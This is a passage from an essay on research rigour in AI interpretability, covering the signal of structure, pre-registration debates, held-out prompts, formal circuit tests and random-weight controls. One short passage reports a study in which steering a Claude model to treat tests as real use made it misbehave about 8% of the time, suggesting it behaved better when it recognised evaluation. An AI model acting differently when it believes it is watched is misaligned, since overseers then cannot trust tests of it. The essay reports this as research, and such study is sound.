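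Olah and Jermyn also give reasons why researchers keep relying on numbers. Scientists in almost any field can read a line plot, whereas showing thousands of features usually takes custom, interactive software. A familiar format is also easy to defend, and its users can feel that they are "in the very worst case still doing science".

### The signal of structure

It is hard to know whether a striking observation is real if the researcher predicted nothing and ran no significance test. Olah and Jermyn suggest looking for what they call the signal of structure, a pattern so elaborate that, even if nobody yet understands it, it must come from the object under study and not from noise, the instrument or some other source.

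Olah and Jermyn describe the signal of structure as an informal version of statistical significance. In an ordinary test, the researcher starts with a particular hypothesis, "hopefully pre-registered", and compares it with a null hypothesis. With the signal of structure, the researcher notices a complex pattern that nobody predicted and rejects noise as an explanation because the pattern is far beyond anything chance could produce. The phrase "hopefully pre-registered" shows that they do not object to pre-registration when there is a hypothesis to test.

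Olah and Jermyn's main example is Robert Hooke's discovery of cells under a microscope. A lens can produce a flare or a blur, but not rows of small walled compartments. They make the same argument about the weights that connect curve detectors in InceptionV1. When Olah and colleagues plotted the weights from an early curve detector to a later one, the strong positive weights lay along the kind of curve the later neuron detects. Olah and Jermyn concede that people might argue about what this means, but say "there's clearly something there".

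They also think that findings like these survive cherry-picking. Hooke's cells would be just as real if he had first looked at hundreds of dull specimens and never mentioned them. Picking out the one significant food from 20 was misleading because each test had a 5% chance of a false positive. Suppose instead that a pattern has a one in a billion chance of arising by accident. Someone who examines 1,000 specimens and reports only the most striking has a chance of being fooled of at most

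1,000 × 10⁻⁹ = 10⁻⁶,

or one in a million. The selection still makes an accident 1,000 times likelier, but it remains very unlikely.

Nobody has needed to calculate such a probability for Hooke's cells. With a picture of a network's weights, researchers usually judge by eye that chance could not have produced the pattern, and this judgement gets less reliable as the pattern gets less striking. Judging by eye would not help with an attention head whose removal makes the right answer 3% less likely. Olah and Jermyn expect plenty of obvious patterns in interpretability because the field is young. In mature fields, they say, people have generally found the obvious patterns already and still have to distinguish subtler effects.

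Olah and Jermyn make an exception for some saliency maps, which can look highly structured even though much of the structure comes from the image itself. In tests that Leavitt and Morcos describe, the maps often closely resembled the output of an edge detector, which uses no information about the network. Olah and Jermyn conclude that the case for such maps needs an experiment or some other argument, not that the maps are worthless.

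This exception may cover more of the field than they suggest. The weights between curve detectors can be examined without an input image, so their structure can't come from one. But most interpretability methods involve running a network on some input. If a sparse autoencoder feature is active on 50 passages about French cooking, the pattern might reflect how the model represents France, or it might reflect how often France and food appear together in the text. Olah and Jermyn say that a researcher has to consider every possible source of structure before relying on it as a signal. For a language model, this usually requires a control, such as the same analysis on a network with random weights, and someone has to decide which control results would count as a problem.

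### Nanda's stages of research

Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, has written about when researchers should move from exploring to testing. His *How I Think About My Research Process* (2025) divides a project into four stages, each with its own aim.

| Stage | Aim |
|---|---|
| Ideation | Choose a problem. |
| Exploration | Gain information. |
| Understanding | Find evidence for and against specific hypotheses. |
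| Distillation | Reduce the findings to a few well-supported claims and communicate them. |

A researcher might start exploring with a loose question, such as what changes inside a language model when a company trains it to be a chatbot. Nanda advises researchers at this stage to run many quick experiments, plot the data in different ways and keep asking whether they are learning anything. He thinks junior researchers often get stuck because they believe they should already have a clear hypothesis and feel bad that they don't. Finding the right question is much of the work, and turning it into a precise hypothesis is often easy after that.

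The understanding stage begins when the researcher has hypotheses specific enough to write down, and some idea of what evidence would show whether they are true. For the chatbot question, one hypothesis might be that the model stores a summary of the user's message at the marker that ends the user's turn. Researchers often return to exploration when a result makes no sense or the hypothesis turns out to be badly posed. In the final stage they have to convince a sceptical outsider, which Nanda considers harder than convincing themselves.

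This is close to the distinction between exploratory and confirmatory research, but Nanda does not ask researchers to file anything when they move from one to the other, or to set aside fresh data for the second. He relies instead on scepticism, which he says takes "constant active effort". He wants researchers to look for other explanations, check for bugs and compare their method with strong, simple alternatives. He thinks the best experiments distinguish between several plausible hypotheses and confirm a prediction that was not obvious.

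Nanda does recommend predictions, because he thinks people learn research judgement by making them and seeing which turn out wrong. He has encouraged beginners to write their predictions down and to pre-register their claims informally. In *Highly Opinionated Advice on How to Write ML Papers*, Nanda (2025) also tells authors to track which results they obtained before formulating a claim and which they obtained after. He finds an explanation fitted to existing results "inherently less impressive" than a prediction that a planned experiment confirms. But he does not ask for a public, dated record, so readers have to trust the author's account of the order of events. An author who has spent months moving between exploration and testing may not remember that order accurately.

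His other safeguards rely less on trust. He wants authors who present selected examples to include randomly chosen ones as well. If they claim only that something exists, one reliable example is enough, which agrees with Olah and Jermyn's point about Hooke. Nanda also tells authors to doubt any exploratory result with a p-value above 0.001, because there are so many possible hypotheses. In the earlier example of 144 irrelevant attention heads, this threshold would cut the expected number of false positives from about seven to 0.14. But a researcher who tested all 3,072 feed-forward neurons in a single layer of GPT-2 small at this threshold would still expect about three false positives.

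Nanda's own experience shows that a prediction can seem to be confirmed and still be wrong. Before his team had its main evidence, he predicted that a toy model would learn a particular algorithm based on representation theory, a branch of algebra. The evidence seemed to support this, and he felt very confident. Later researchers found that the model had learned a different algorithm, which also involved representation theory. Registration would have proved that the prediction came first, but the explanation would still have been wrong. A test against the second algorithm might have exposed the mistake, if anyone had thought of that algorithm at the time.

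### Seeing a structure and explaining it

Hooke could be certain that he had seen something without knowing what it was. Nearly two centuries later, in 1839, Theodor Schwann made three claims about cells, which Olah and colleagues quote in *Zoom In*. Two of them have lasted, that the cell is the basic unit of living things and that it is both a distinct entity and a building block of organisms. The third, that cells form in much the same way as crystals, was completely wrong, even though the existence of cells was never in doubt. Olah and colleagues tell the story to defend bold speculation, but it also shows that the signal of structure can do little to separate a good explanation from a bad one.

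Leavitt and Morcos's warning about vivid images applies here too. Researchers can get a feeling of understanding from the explanation as easily as from the structure, so those who are rightly sure of the structure may become too sure of the explanation.

The claim that some neurons detect curves has held up better than Schwann's third claim, largely because researchers tested it as well as observing the neurons. Olah and colleagues gave seven arguments for it. They showed, for example, that artificial images of curves activate the neurons, while straight lines and sharp corners activate them only weakly. They also rotated images that activated one detector, and found that it gradually stopped responding while the detector for the next orientation began to respond. Their last argument was that they could set the weights of a new circuit by hand, using only their account of how the neurons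 work, and get something that behaves much like the original. *Curve Circuits* (2021) includes a comparison in which the hand-built neurons came close to the natural ones across a range of curve sizes and orientations.

The hand-built circuit is a demanding test even without registration, since a wrong account of the algorithm would probably have produced neurons that did not work. Registration would have added a standard for how close the match had to be and a record of how many attempts it took.

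Even so, the original account was incomplete. Olah and colleagues had written that the curve neurons together cover the full range of orientations. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) found more curve-detecting features in gaps between the orientations of the known ones. These features do not correspond to single neurons, and studying the known neurons more closely would not have revealed them. The finding is consistent with the claim that the network detects curves, but it weakens the claim that a family of neurons does all of the detection.

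### Whether the field is still young

Olah and Jermyn's argument depends on interpretability being immature, and not everyone agrees that it is. In *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic* (2025), Lee Sharkey draws on Thomas Kuhn's account of how sciences develop, in which a new field has no agreed theory until researchers settle on a paradigm, a shared set of concepts, methods and standards. Sharkey argues that interpretability skipped this first phase because it took its paradigm from computational neuroscience. Neuroscientists already thought of networks as representing things through patterns of activity across many neurons, and they already disabled parts of brains to see what would happen.

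Within that paradigm, Sharkey identifies two waves. During the first, from about 2012 to 2021, many people doubted that neural networks contained any understandable structure, so researchers could contribute simply by documenting some, and they eventually won the argument. The second wave began in 2022 and centred on sparse autoencoders and related methods. Sharkey thinks it had reached a crisis by 2025, when researchers still had no satisfactory definition of a feature, larger autoencoders tended to split features into smaller ones, and results on practical tasks were mixed.

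The signal of structure suited the first wave, when the question was whether there was anything to find. It is less useful for deciding whether an autoencoder has divided a model into the right features, because a wrong division can also look highly structured. But Olah and Jermyn's argument still applies to a field that cannot define its basic unit. Sharkey accepts that interpretability could reasonably count as pre-paradigmatic if one sees it as a branch of machine learning. When one reader asked what difference this should make to a typical researcher, Sharkey was not sure that it should make much. Another reader suggested simply saying that the field "lacks good paradigms".

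It may be more useful to ask how mature a particular question is. Nobody can list all the ways a language model might plan a long answer. But probes built on sparse autoencoder features can only cope with unfamiliar data better than ordinary probes, worse, or about as well, so a researcher can pre-register a test of which is true even if nobody agrees on what a feature is.

Nanda's team made that prediction, and it mostly failed. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) recounts this and announces that the team was giving up the goal of reverse-engineering whole networks. Nanda described the same change in a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*. The team had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, and had judged them by how accurately they could reconstruct a model's activations with few features active. It came to think that it had learned little this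 way, because nobody could say what a given amount of error meant for understanding the model. Olah and Jermyn make the same complaint about metrics. But it was the failed prediction about probes, together with poor results on other tasks, that persuaded the team to cut back its work on autoencoders.

The team now wants every project to include a "proxy task", an objective test that shows whether the work is making progress towards a larger goal. In a project that aims at understanding, the task can be as simple as predicting an intervention's effect and then trying it. Researchers may still explore freely at the start, but they should set a time limit, ideally about two weeks, and then look for a task that confirms what they think they have found. If they cannot find one, they should usually move on.

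One reader objected that this would lead people away from the most important discoveries, since neither Newton nor Darwin could have said in advance what their theories would be good for. The Google DeepMind team concedes that undirected research may produce the biggest breakthroughs and that some people should do it, but thinks too many interpretability researchers already favour it. The team also describes a looser approach that has worked well for Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic. In 2025, Lindsey's team wondered what would happen if it steered Claude Sonnet 4.5 towards treating tests as real use. The model had shown no misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's existing tests, but with steering it misbehaved about 8% of the time. Lindsey finds objective tasks useful for checking a result at the end, but not much help before that. The Google DeepMind team attributes the success of Lindsey's team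 partly to unusually good judgement and early access to new models, which most researchers do not have.

Both teams want a test at the end, but Google DeepMind allows researchers to choose the task after they have seen their results, which is risky. In one of its examples, researchers studying why models make things up found features that seemed to be active when a model recognized a person or thing it knew facts about. Steering with these features could make the model invent an answer where it would have said "I don't know", or say "I don't know" to a simple question. The team admits that there are many ways to find a steering direction that disrupts such answers. It considers this one convincing because the search that found the features had nothing to do with refusing to answer. That is a good reason, but a reader still cannot tell whether this was the first intervention the researchers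 tried or the tenth. They had a specific hypothesis by the end of their exploration, and could have taken a few minutes to record the effect they expected before steering.

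## The case against the exploratory–confirmatory distinction

The number of interventions the Google DeepMind researchers tried matters only if a result's history should affect how much readers believe it. Some psychologists and philosophers think it seldom should, provided that researchers publish enough about the result itself. Others accept that history matters but think "exploratory" and "confirmatory" are poor labels for it.

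### Two definitions

In *Does Preregistration Improve the Credibility of Research Findings?*, the psychologist Mark Rubin (2020) objects to both of the usual definitions of a confirmatory analysis. One defines it as an analysis that the researcher registered. Under this definition, calling confirmatory results more credible is circular, since it amounts to saying that registered results are more credible because they are registered. Wagenmakers and colleagues, who wanted to reserve the word "confirmatory" for registered analyses, would answer that registration matters because it shows that the data did not shape the analysis.

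On the other definition, an analysis is confirmatory if the hypothesis came before the results. Rubin points out that a hypothesis can be new to the researcher even though others have already proposed it. Suppose a researcher notices that the men in a study reported higher self-esteem than the women, and then finds that earlier authors had proposed this in print before the study began. In Rubin's view, it matters whether the hypothesis follows from independent theory and evidence or whether somebody derived it from the result it now explains. He considers the order in which the researcher learned of the result and the hypothesis irrelevant to the evidence.

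Rubin distinguishes two kinds of transparency. Registration provides historical transparency, which lets readers compare what researchers did with what they had planned. Contemporary transparency lets readers compare what researchers did with what else they could reasonably have done. It requires researchers to explain their reasons clearly, share their data and code, and check that the conclusion holds under other sensible analyses. Rubin reviews 17 supposed benefits of registration and concludes that it adds nothing to credibility where contemporary transparency is available.

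His most disputable claim is that a researcher who runs many tests sometimes need not correct for them. For example, a researcher might test 20 colours of jelly bean for a link with acne and get a significant result only for green. If the researcher claims that jelly beans in general are linked to acne, all 20 tests bear on the claim and the significance threshold needs correcting. If the claim is only about green ones, Rubin sees no need to correct for the other 19 tests or even to mention them. He compares this to a woman who takes a pregnancy test and a drug test and reports only the pregnancy. But she had both questions before she took the tests, whereas the researcher had no interest in green until its result was significant. If no colour has any effect, a researcher who reports whichever colour is significant will have a false result to report 64% of the time, as with the 20 foods.

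Open data would at least show that there were 20 colours, but they reveal less about an ablation study, because results for other components exist only if somebody ran those ablations and saved the results. A reader with a copy of GPT-2 small can still ablate the remaining heads in minutes, which is the kind of check Rubin recommends. But as Vaccaro pointed out, published code omits the prompts that the researcher tried and dropped. Rubin concedes that many researchers disclose too little, and that registration may then provide useful information.

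### Prediction and accommodation

Philosophers have long argued over the closely related question of whether evidence supports a theory better when the theory predicted it than when someone built the theory to fit it (accommodation). Predictivists hold that it does.

Astronomers knew about an anomaly in Mercury's orbit before Einstein developed general relativity, yet physicists took it as strong support for the theory. Whether a fact supports a theory therefore cannot depend only on which came first. Many philosophers say instead that a theory predicts a fact if its author did not use the fact to build it. Alan Musgrave pointed out that if two scientists arrive at the same theory, one using data sets P and Q and the other using only P, then on this view Q seems to support the theory only for the second scientist, even though the theory and the data are the same.

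John Worrall's answer, which Choi discusses, depends on whether the author needed the fact to build the theory, regardless of what the author was thinking at the time. Philip Gosse, a creationist, proposed that God had made the Earth with ancient-looking fossils already in it. The fossils fit this theory only because Gosse adjusted it to fit them, so they give nobody else a reason to accept creationism. Astronomers also adjusted a theory when they added an unseen planet to Newton's account to explain the irregular motion of Uranus. But their version predicted a new planet, and the discovery of Neptune supported Newton's theory itself.

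Rubin and Donkin (2022), in *Exploratory hypothesis tests can be more compelling than confirmatory hypothesis tests*, use this reasoning to argue against registration. They accept that a result cannot support a hypothesis if it helped motivate that hypothesis. But a researcher can form a hypothesis from one result and test it on a separate result from the same data. A result can also prompt a researcher to deduce a hypothesis from older theory, and the deduction then does not depend on the result. Readers can detect circular reasoning by checking the stated reasons for a hypothesis, so they call registration "a blunt and unnecessary tool" for detecting it. They claim only that some exploratory tests are more compelling than some confirmatory ones.

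Choi defends registration on the weaker view that a successful prediction is a sign of something else good, such as a reliable method, without claiming that prediction is better in itself. In an example from Patrick Maher, 99 coin flips show no apparent pattern. Peter predicted every flip correctly, while Adel wrote down the results afterwards, and both now say that the next flip will be heads. Their lists of 100 flips are identical, but Peter's record suggests that he has a method that works. Such a record is informative only if it includes the failures, and a registry makes failures easier to find.

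The philosopher Marc Lange replied that if the flips had strictly alternated between heads and tails, Adel's forecast would be as good as Peter's. Olah and Jermyn make a similar point about the signal of structure. Choi adds that someone can produce a regular pattern by leaving out results. If a registration lists 35 planned flips and the paper reports 20 that alternate perfectly, readers have reason to be suspicious.

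Choi's best reply to Rubin and Donkin is that in a young field, a researcher can find a theoretical reason for almost anything. This makes it hard to see whether a theory needed the data, which Worrall thought anyone could see in a mature science. Gelman and Loken imagined a study of how Democrats and Republicans do on a maths problem about either healthcare or the military. A researcher could justify analysing only the men by saying that men are more ideological, or only the women by saying that women are more sensitive to context. Interpretability has the same weakness. If an early attention head turns out to matter for recalling capitals, a researcher can say that it must be identifying the country, and if a late one does, that it must be retrieving the answer. Either explanation would seem good to a reader who checked it.

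Finnur Dellsén argues that accommodation, which means fitting a theory to data already collected, has one advantage over prediction. Researchers who have staked their reputations on a prediction have a motive to tamper with the data, while those who fit a theory afterwards can accept whatever they find. Choi replies that a registered plan leaves less room for tampering, and that researchers who fit theories afterwards still prefer some theories to others.

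### Severity and changes of plan

The psychologist Daniël Lakens has defended pre-registration on different grounds, arguing that it lets readers judge how severe a test was. In *Preregistration does not improve the transparent evaluation of severity in Popper’s philosophy*, Rubin (2025) replies that whether it does depends on what severity means.

The philosopher Deborah Mayo argues that a test's severity depends on the whole procedure, including any tests the researcher ran but did not report. If a researcher registers three independent tests at the 5% level and reports only the one that passed, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95³ ≈ 0.14. Readers can find the other two tests in the registration, and Rubin accepts that a precise registration can help them judge severity in Mayo's sense.

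Karl Popper measured severity differently. Write *e* for the evidence, *h* for the hypothesis and *b* for background knowledge. The severity of the test is then

p(*e* | *h*, *b*) / p(*e* | *b*).

Suppose patching an attention head is 90% likely to change the model's output from "Paris" to "Rome" if a hypothesis about that head is true, but only 1% likely given background knowledge alone. The severity of the test is the ratio of these probabilities, 90, whether the researcher predicted the change or found it by accident. Popper also wanted tests for which an accepted rival theory predicts a different result. Other scientists can judge in open debate whether a test meets these criteria without knowing what the researcher had planned.

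However, the answer depends on how one describes the evidence. If the evidence is that at least one of 144 heads changed the model's answer, and each irrelevant head has an independent 1% chance of doing so, background knowledge makes it about 76% likely and the severity falls to about 1.3. Rubin would count only the result for the chosen head as evidence, because that is the test the researcher formally reports. Mayo would object that the report leaves out how the researcher chose the head.

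Rubin also argues that registration fails even by Mayo's standard if researchers may depart from the plan. Suppose a researcher registers a Student's t-test, finds that the two groups vary by different amounts, and switches to Welch's t-test, which allows for that. The change is sensible, but Mayo's error rates cover hypothetical repetitions of the study, so they also depend on the changes the researcher would have made with other samples, as Gelman and Loken argued. Nobody knows how many tests those changes add up to. Even a study that follows its plan exactly has this problem if the researchers would have changed the plan for different data. Rubin concludes that registration does not help readers judge severity when departures are allowed. He cites two studies of registered psychology research, which found at least one departure in 59% and 93% of cases.

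Lakens answers that other researchers can check whether the result holds under the defensible alternatives. Rubin thinks this ignores the hypothetical repetitions of the study. But even when error rates are unknown, one can be much lower than another. Readers can run both Student's test and Welch's if they know that Welch's replaced Student's, but without a plan to consult they don't know which analysis the researcher started with.

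Rubin also accepts that registration is useful where researchers can safely treat the plan as fixed, as in factory quality control. Many interpretability experiments are closer to this than psychology experiments are. A network's weights do not change, no participants drop out, and the researcher can register the analysis as a script that returns pass or fail. But a script cannot make a bad measure valid, as the example of the French wine neuron showed.

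### Exploration as a practice

*Toward a More Accurate Notion of Exploratory Research (And Why it Matters)* (Feest and Devezer, 2025) criticizes how reformers such as Wagenmakers and colleagues define exploration, and sets aside whether unplanned analyses can confirm anything. The reformers define exploratory research as research that lacks a hypothesis fixed before seeing the data. Feest and Devezer argue that this definition leaves no room for exploration guided by theory. It also makes invalid statistics acceptable as long as researchers label them exploratory, although there is no reason to expect misused tests to produce good hypotheses. And it lets researchers report only the patterns they like, although exploration is supposed to survey a subject thoroughly. They note that exploration needs a plan and reliable tools, as an Arctic expedition does.

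In their account, exploratory researchers systematically vary the conditions of an experiment or model when they do not yet know whether their concepts fit. They are like someone looking for food in unfamiliar country, who needs some idea of how food looks and smells but may come back with a broader idea of what is edible. Exploration also includes deciding which data to produce. Reanalysing data left over from an experiment on one hypothesis limits what a researcher can find.

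Feest and Devezer's account of exploration describes good interpretability work better than the usual definition does. "Feature" is an open concept of the kind they discuss. Suppose one researcher patches every layer and word position on several sets of prompts and reports all the effects, while another scrolls through a sparse autoencoder's features and publishes three striking ones. Neither made a prediction, but only the first is exploring in Feest and Devezer's sense.

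Feest and Devezer's account is compatible with registration, which they agree can make research more transparent. A researcher can register the range of a search without predicting what it will find, as van Miltenburg and colleagues proposed for error analysis. *Means to valuable exploration* also suggests a way to keep the distinction without relying on dates. A claim counts as confirmed if it passes a severe test, and researchers should report exploratory steps as openly as confirmatory ones. Readers would still need enough information to judge how severe the test was.

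### A dialogue about language research

*A Two-Sided Discussion of Preregistration of NLP Research* (Søgaard, Hershcovich and de Lhoneux, 2023) replies to van Miltenburg and colleagues through two invented philosophers: Zeny, who favours registration, and Socart, who doubts it.

Socart worries that registration would push the field towards confirmatory work. In 2019, researchers found that what a multilingual language model had learned in one language carried over to others, most easily between languages with similar structures. Socart asks how they could have foreseen which kind of similarity would matter. Zeny answers that they could have defined the range of the search in advance, or called the work exploratory and not registered it. But if registration becomes prestigious, Socart says, supervisors will steer their students towards studies that can be registered. Zeny would welcome that,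 which is a weak answer in a field where researchers cannot yet list their hypotheses. Søgaard and colleagues offer a better answer, that reviewers should accept unregistered papers that are clearly labelled exploratory.

Socart also worries that researchers will look first and register afterwards. He imagines Hippocrates with ten wounded soldiers and two hypotheses, that the heart is the seat of compassion and that the brain is the seat of reason. Hippocrates examines the soldiers, sees that only the second hypothesis looks promising, and registers that one. The failed hypothesis goes unreported, and the "prediction" describes something he has already seen. Zeny suggests requiring registration before data collection. Socart objects that this would allow only one registered study per data set, when few papers in the field introduce new data. Zeny replies that new test sets would benefit the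 field. This reply is stronger in interpretability, because new sentences are very easy to produce, though testing the same network on new sentences cannot show that a finding holds in other networks.

Søgaard and colleagues recommend registration only for confirmatory studies in which a mistake would have serious consequences, as in medical or legal applications. They think other researchers can rerun the rest and correct errors quickly. By this standard, a claim about curve detectors would not need registration, but a claim that a probe can detect when a model is lying might, if a company meant to rely on the probe.

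### Registration as a guard against self-deception

Psychologists who build mathematical models of memory or decision-making have raised similar objections. At a 2018 conference, Richard Shiffrin argued against the general use of registration on the grounds that most scientific progress comes from unexpected results. *Don't Interfere with my Art*, a post by Wagenmakers and a co-author on the blog Bayesian Spectacles, replies that registration does not forbid unexpected results, as Vaccaro also later argued. The post describes registration as protection without drawbacks against biases that everyone has.

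The post explains one such bias as a double update. A modeller notices a pattern in the data that makes an unlikely model seem worth trying, then fits the model to the same data and counts the good fit as new evidence. Suppose the prior odds on the model are 1 to 10 and the data favour it by a factor of 5. The odds should rise to 1 to 2, a probability of about 33%. Counting the data twice raises them to 5 to 2, or about 71%.

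This is a good reply to Rubin and Donkin's advice to look for circularity in the published reasons. The first update happens in the modeller's head and may not appear in the paper. In one of the Bayesian Spectacles examples, the invented Dr. deVille finds that her memory model works for everyone except dog owners. She adjusts it and reports that the model predicts the effect only in people without dogs. A reader could find her reasoning flawless without knowing that she adjusted the model after seeing the dog owners' results.

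Wagenmakers and his co-author concede that registration is least useful at the start of model building, particularly in a new field, where it may not be worth the time. They want researchers to register a test of the finished model on new data. When Danielle Navarro suggested keeping a detailed lab notebook instead, they answered that its first entry would already be an informal registration. Their case is weaker if Rubin is right to suspect that researchers who commit to a plan become less willing to hear criticism of it or look for a better one.

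### One ablation, found in two ways

Suppose Maria predicts that a particular attention head in GPT-2 small helps the model recall capitals. She pre-registers the head, the sentences and the method, then runs the ablation once. The probability of the right answer falls by 3%, which is statistically significant at the 1% level. Jonas makes no prediction. He ablates all 144 heads on the same sentences and reports the same head, with the same 3% drop.

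Wagenmakers would tell readers to treat Maria's result as evidence, but to treat Jonas's as a suggestion and ignore its p-value. Mayo's reasoning leads to a similar conclusion. If no head mattered and the tests were independent, Maria had a 1% chance of a positive result, while Jonas had a 76% chance of at least one. Rubin's answer would depend on what Jonas claims. If Jonas makes a claim only about this head, and publishes his reasons, data and code, readers should believe him as much as they believe Maria. If he claims that the model has some head for capitals, all 144 tests count, so each needs a p-value below about 0.00035, and his result is too weak to pass.

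Choi would see Maria's success as a sign that whatever led her to the head is reliable. Feest and Devezer would presumably want the results for all 144 heads, which could be more informative about the network than Maria's single test. Søgaard and colleagues would ask what harm a mistake could do.

A hypothetical example shows where the disagreement matters. Suppose that 3 of the 144 heads really affect the recall of capitals, and that the test detects such a head 80% of the time and wrongly passes any other head 1% of the time. A search of all 144 heads would then find, on average, 2.4 real heads and 1.41 false ones, so about 63% of the heads that pass would be real.

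| How the researcher found the head | Chance that it matters |
|---|---|
| Jonas tests all 144 heads, with one analysis each | 63% |
| Maria registers a head that she picked at random | 63% |
| Maria registers a head on the basis of a theory that is right half the time | 99% |
| Jonas tries 12 independent analyses per head and counts any pass | At most 16% |

The first two figures support Rubin, since searching through the heads does no harm in itself and registering a random guess doesn't help. Maria's advantage comes from having a theory, and her registration shows that she had it beforehand. The last figure is worrying because if Jonas reports only one head and one analysis, readers cannot tell whether the chance is 63% or 16%.

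Jonas can test that head alone on new sentences. If it passes again at the 1% level, the 63% figure rises to over 99% and the 16% figure to about 94%. Rubin would be satisfied if Jonas published the data and code for this second test, but Wagenmakers would want him to register the test first, because otherwise readers would have to trust that he ran it only once.

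## The case for other safeguards

Many researchers would be satisfied with Jonas's second test, whether or not it was registered. They want interpretability to be more rigorous, but would rather rely on fresh data, better statistics or public criticism than on a plan filed in advance. These safeguards and registration each catch some errors that the other misses.

### Held-out prompts and models

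The simplest safeguard is to split the prompts before looking at any results, choose components using one part, and measure their effect on the other. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, used 7,063 prompts to select candidate features and a separate 1,755 to measure the effects of intervening on them. In their opening example, a model completes "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Ablating the feature that ranked first by its association with the answer hardly changed the probability of "Turkish", while ablating the one that ranked 23rd raised it from 0.349 to 0.403. They report that they picked this example with a rule they wrote after the main analyses.

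A random split protects only against accidents of sampling. If all the prompts share a quirk, both parts of the split will have it. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a feature that seemed to control when a model refuses a request. Researchers had found it using text formatted as chat, but it failed on ordinary web text. Holding out a different kind of text would have revealed this, but holding out a random half of the chats would not have.

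Researchers can also hold out a model, by developing a hypothesis on one model and testing it on another. This catches findings that are specific to the first model. However, the seventh head in layer 9 of one model has no obvious counterpart in another, so the researcher needs a rule for finding the equivalent, and a loose rule brings back the choices that the test was meant to remove. The protocol in *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) allows only the layer to vary between models and selects it on development data.

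Testing on fresh data cannot make up for a poor measure. Researchers often judge a circuit by its faithfulness, meaning how closely the circuit on its own reproduces the whole model's behaviour. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) ran each automatic circuit-finding method 30 times per task, with 100 prompts per run and separate prompts for evaluation. The more faithful of two circuits sometimes did worse at the task on the held-out prompts. In one group of such pairs, choosing the more faithful circuit lowered task performance by an average of 11.75 percentage points.

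Reusing the held-out prompts is a more serious problem, because a researcher whose hypothesis fails on them can revise it and try again. After ten independent attempts at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false success is about 40%.

*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015) describes a "reusable holdout", which puts an algorithm between the analyst and the held-out data. The analyst submits hypotheses and learns so little from each reply that overfitting is provably unlikely, up to a number of queries that depends on the size of the data set. *The Generic Holdout* (2018) restricts the replies to yes or no. Interpretability researchers can often write new prompts instead of reusing old ones, but selective reporting can still mislead. If there is no effect, someone who runs ten tests at the 5% significance level, each on a fresh set of prompts, still has about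 a 40% chance of getting at least one false positive to report.

Held-out data can substitute for registration only if readers know how often the researcher used them. *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling* (2023) recommends using both. Testing on unseen data is already standard in predictive modelling, and the paper proposes adding one registration before the researcher trains the model and another before the final test.

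### Formal tests of circuits

*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2024) provides strict statistical tests for three things researchers usually mean when they say they have found a circuit: the circuit should do the task as well as the whole model, the model should be unable to do the task without it, and it should contain nothing superfluous. The paper also includes two easier tests that compare the circuit with random circuits.

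They tried the tests on six circuits. Two were in networks compiled from a hand-written program, so the right answer was known. Other researchers had discovered the remaining four:

- **Indirect object:** GPT-2 small completes "When Mary and John went for a walk, John gave an apple to" with "Mary".
- **Greater-than:** GPT-2 small completes "The war lasted from the year 1973 to the year 19" with a number above 73.
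- **Induction:** a two-layer model repeats a sequence it has seen before, such as "Dursley" after "Durs".
- **Docstring:** a four-layer model predicts the next variable name in the description of a Python function.

In the strict tests, the null hypothesis describes a good circuit, so a circuit passes if the researcher cannot reject it. A circuit passes the two easier tests if the researcher can reject their null hypotheses.

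| Test by Shi and colleagues | Null hypothesis | The four discovered circuits |
|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | The circuit outscores the model on 40% to 60% of prompts. | All fail. |
| Independence | Without the circuit, the model's scores are unrelated to its normal scores. | Induction passes, the others fail. |
| Minimality | Removing a given connection changes the score more than removing a useless one does, over 90% of the time. | Induction passes, indirect object and greater-than fail, docstring is unclear. |
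| Sufficiency | The circuit is more faithful than a random circuit less than 90% of the time. | All pass. The random circuits had 30% of the model's connections for induction and docstring, and 90% for the other two. |
| Partial necessity | Removing the circuit does more damage than removing a random one at most 90% of the time. | All pass against random circuits from the rest of the model. Docstring fails against random circuits from the whole model. |

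For the minimality test, Shi and colleagues needed examples of useless connections, so they added a random path to the circuit and assumed it did nothing. They then tested every connection in the circuit, with a Bonferroni correction for the number of tests.

The compiled circuits passed all three strict tests, which suggests that the tests are fair. The discovered circuits were much better than random but fell well short of the ideal. The indirect-object circuit outscored the full model on 24% of prompts, and the others did so on 10% or fewer. A circuit as good as the full model would outscore it on about half. Shi and colleagues could remove about half the connections in the greater-than circuit without making it less faithful. The docstring circuit passes the minimality test according to the main text but fails it according to the appendix.

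These tests can catch a circuit that is incomplete or padded, which registration cannot do by itself. However, a bad circuit is more likely to pass the strict tests when it is tested on fewer prompts. Suppose a circuit outscores the model on only 30% of prompts, so it ought to fail the equivalence test. It would fail about 90% of the time with 200 prompts, but only about 15% of the time with ten. A researcher could therefore make a pass more likely by using fewer prompts. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they did not study how often bad circuits pass.

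The sufficiency test has a different weakness. A researcher who generates 50 random circuits and keeps the most faithful has a 99.5% chance (1 − 0.9⁵⁰) of getting one in the top tenth of random circuits for faithfulness, which is all the test requires. Passing would then be weak evidence that the model uses that circuit.

The type of ablation also affects the results. When Shi and colleagues replaced activations with those from a similar prompt, removing the entire model did less damage than removing only the greater-than or indirect-object circuit. This did not happen when they replaced activations with zeros instead. They warn that their tests could be p-hacked. Registering the number of prompts, the type of ablation and the comparison circuits would make that harder.

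### Testing against explicit alternatives

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and found parts of its brain that seemed to respond. They had tested many small regions without correcting for the number of tests. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability has the same problem and some deeper ones. It recommends that researchers treat an explanation as a statistical estimate, report its uncertainty, and test it against specific alternatives.

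The most basic alternative is that the method would have found something similar in a network that had learned nothing. To test this, the researcher makes *B* copies of the network with random weights, applies the whole method to each, and counts how many score at least as well as the real network. The p-value is

p = (1 + number of random copies that score at least as well) / (*B* + 1).

Twenty copies are enough to reach the 5% level, since 1/21 ≈ 0.048. In one demonstration, probes for whether a film review was positive beat guessing at every layer of BERT, an older language model, but they did not significantly beat probes on 100 random copies at any layer.

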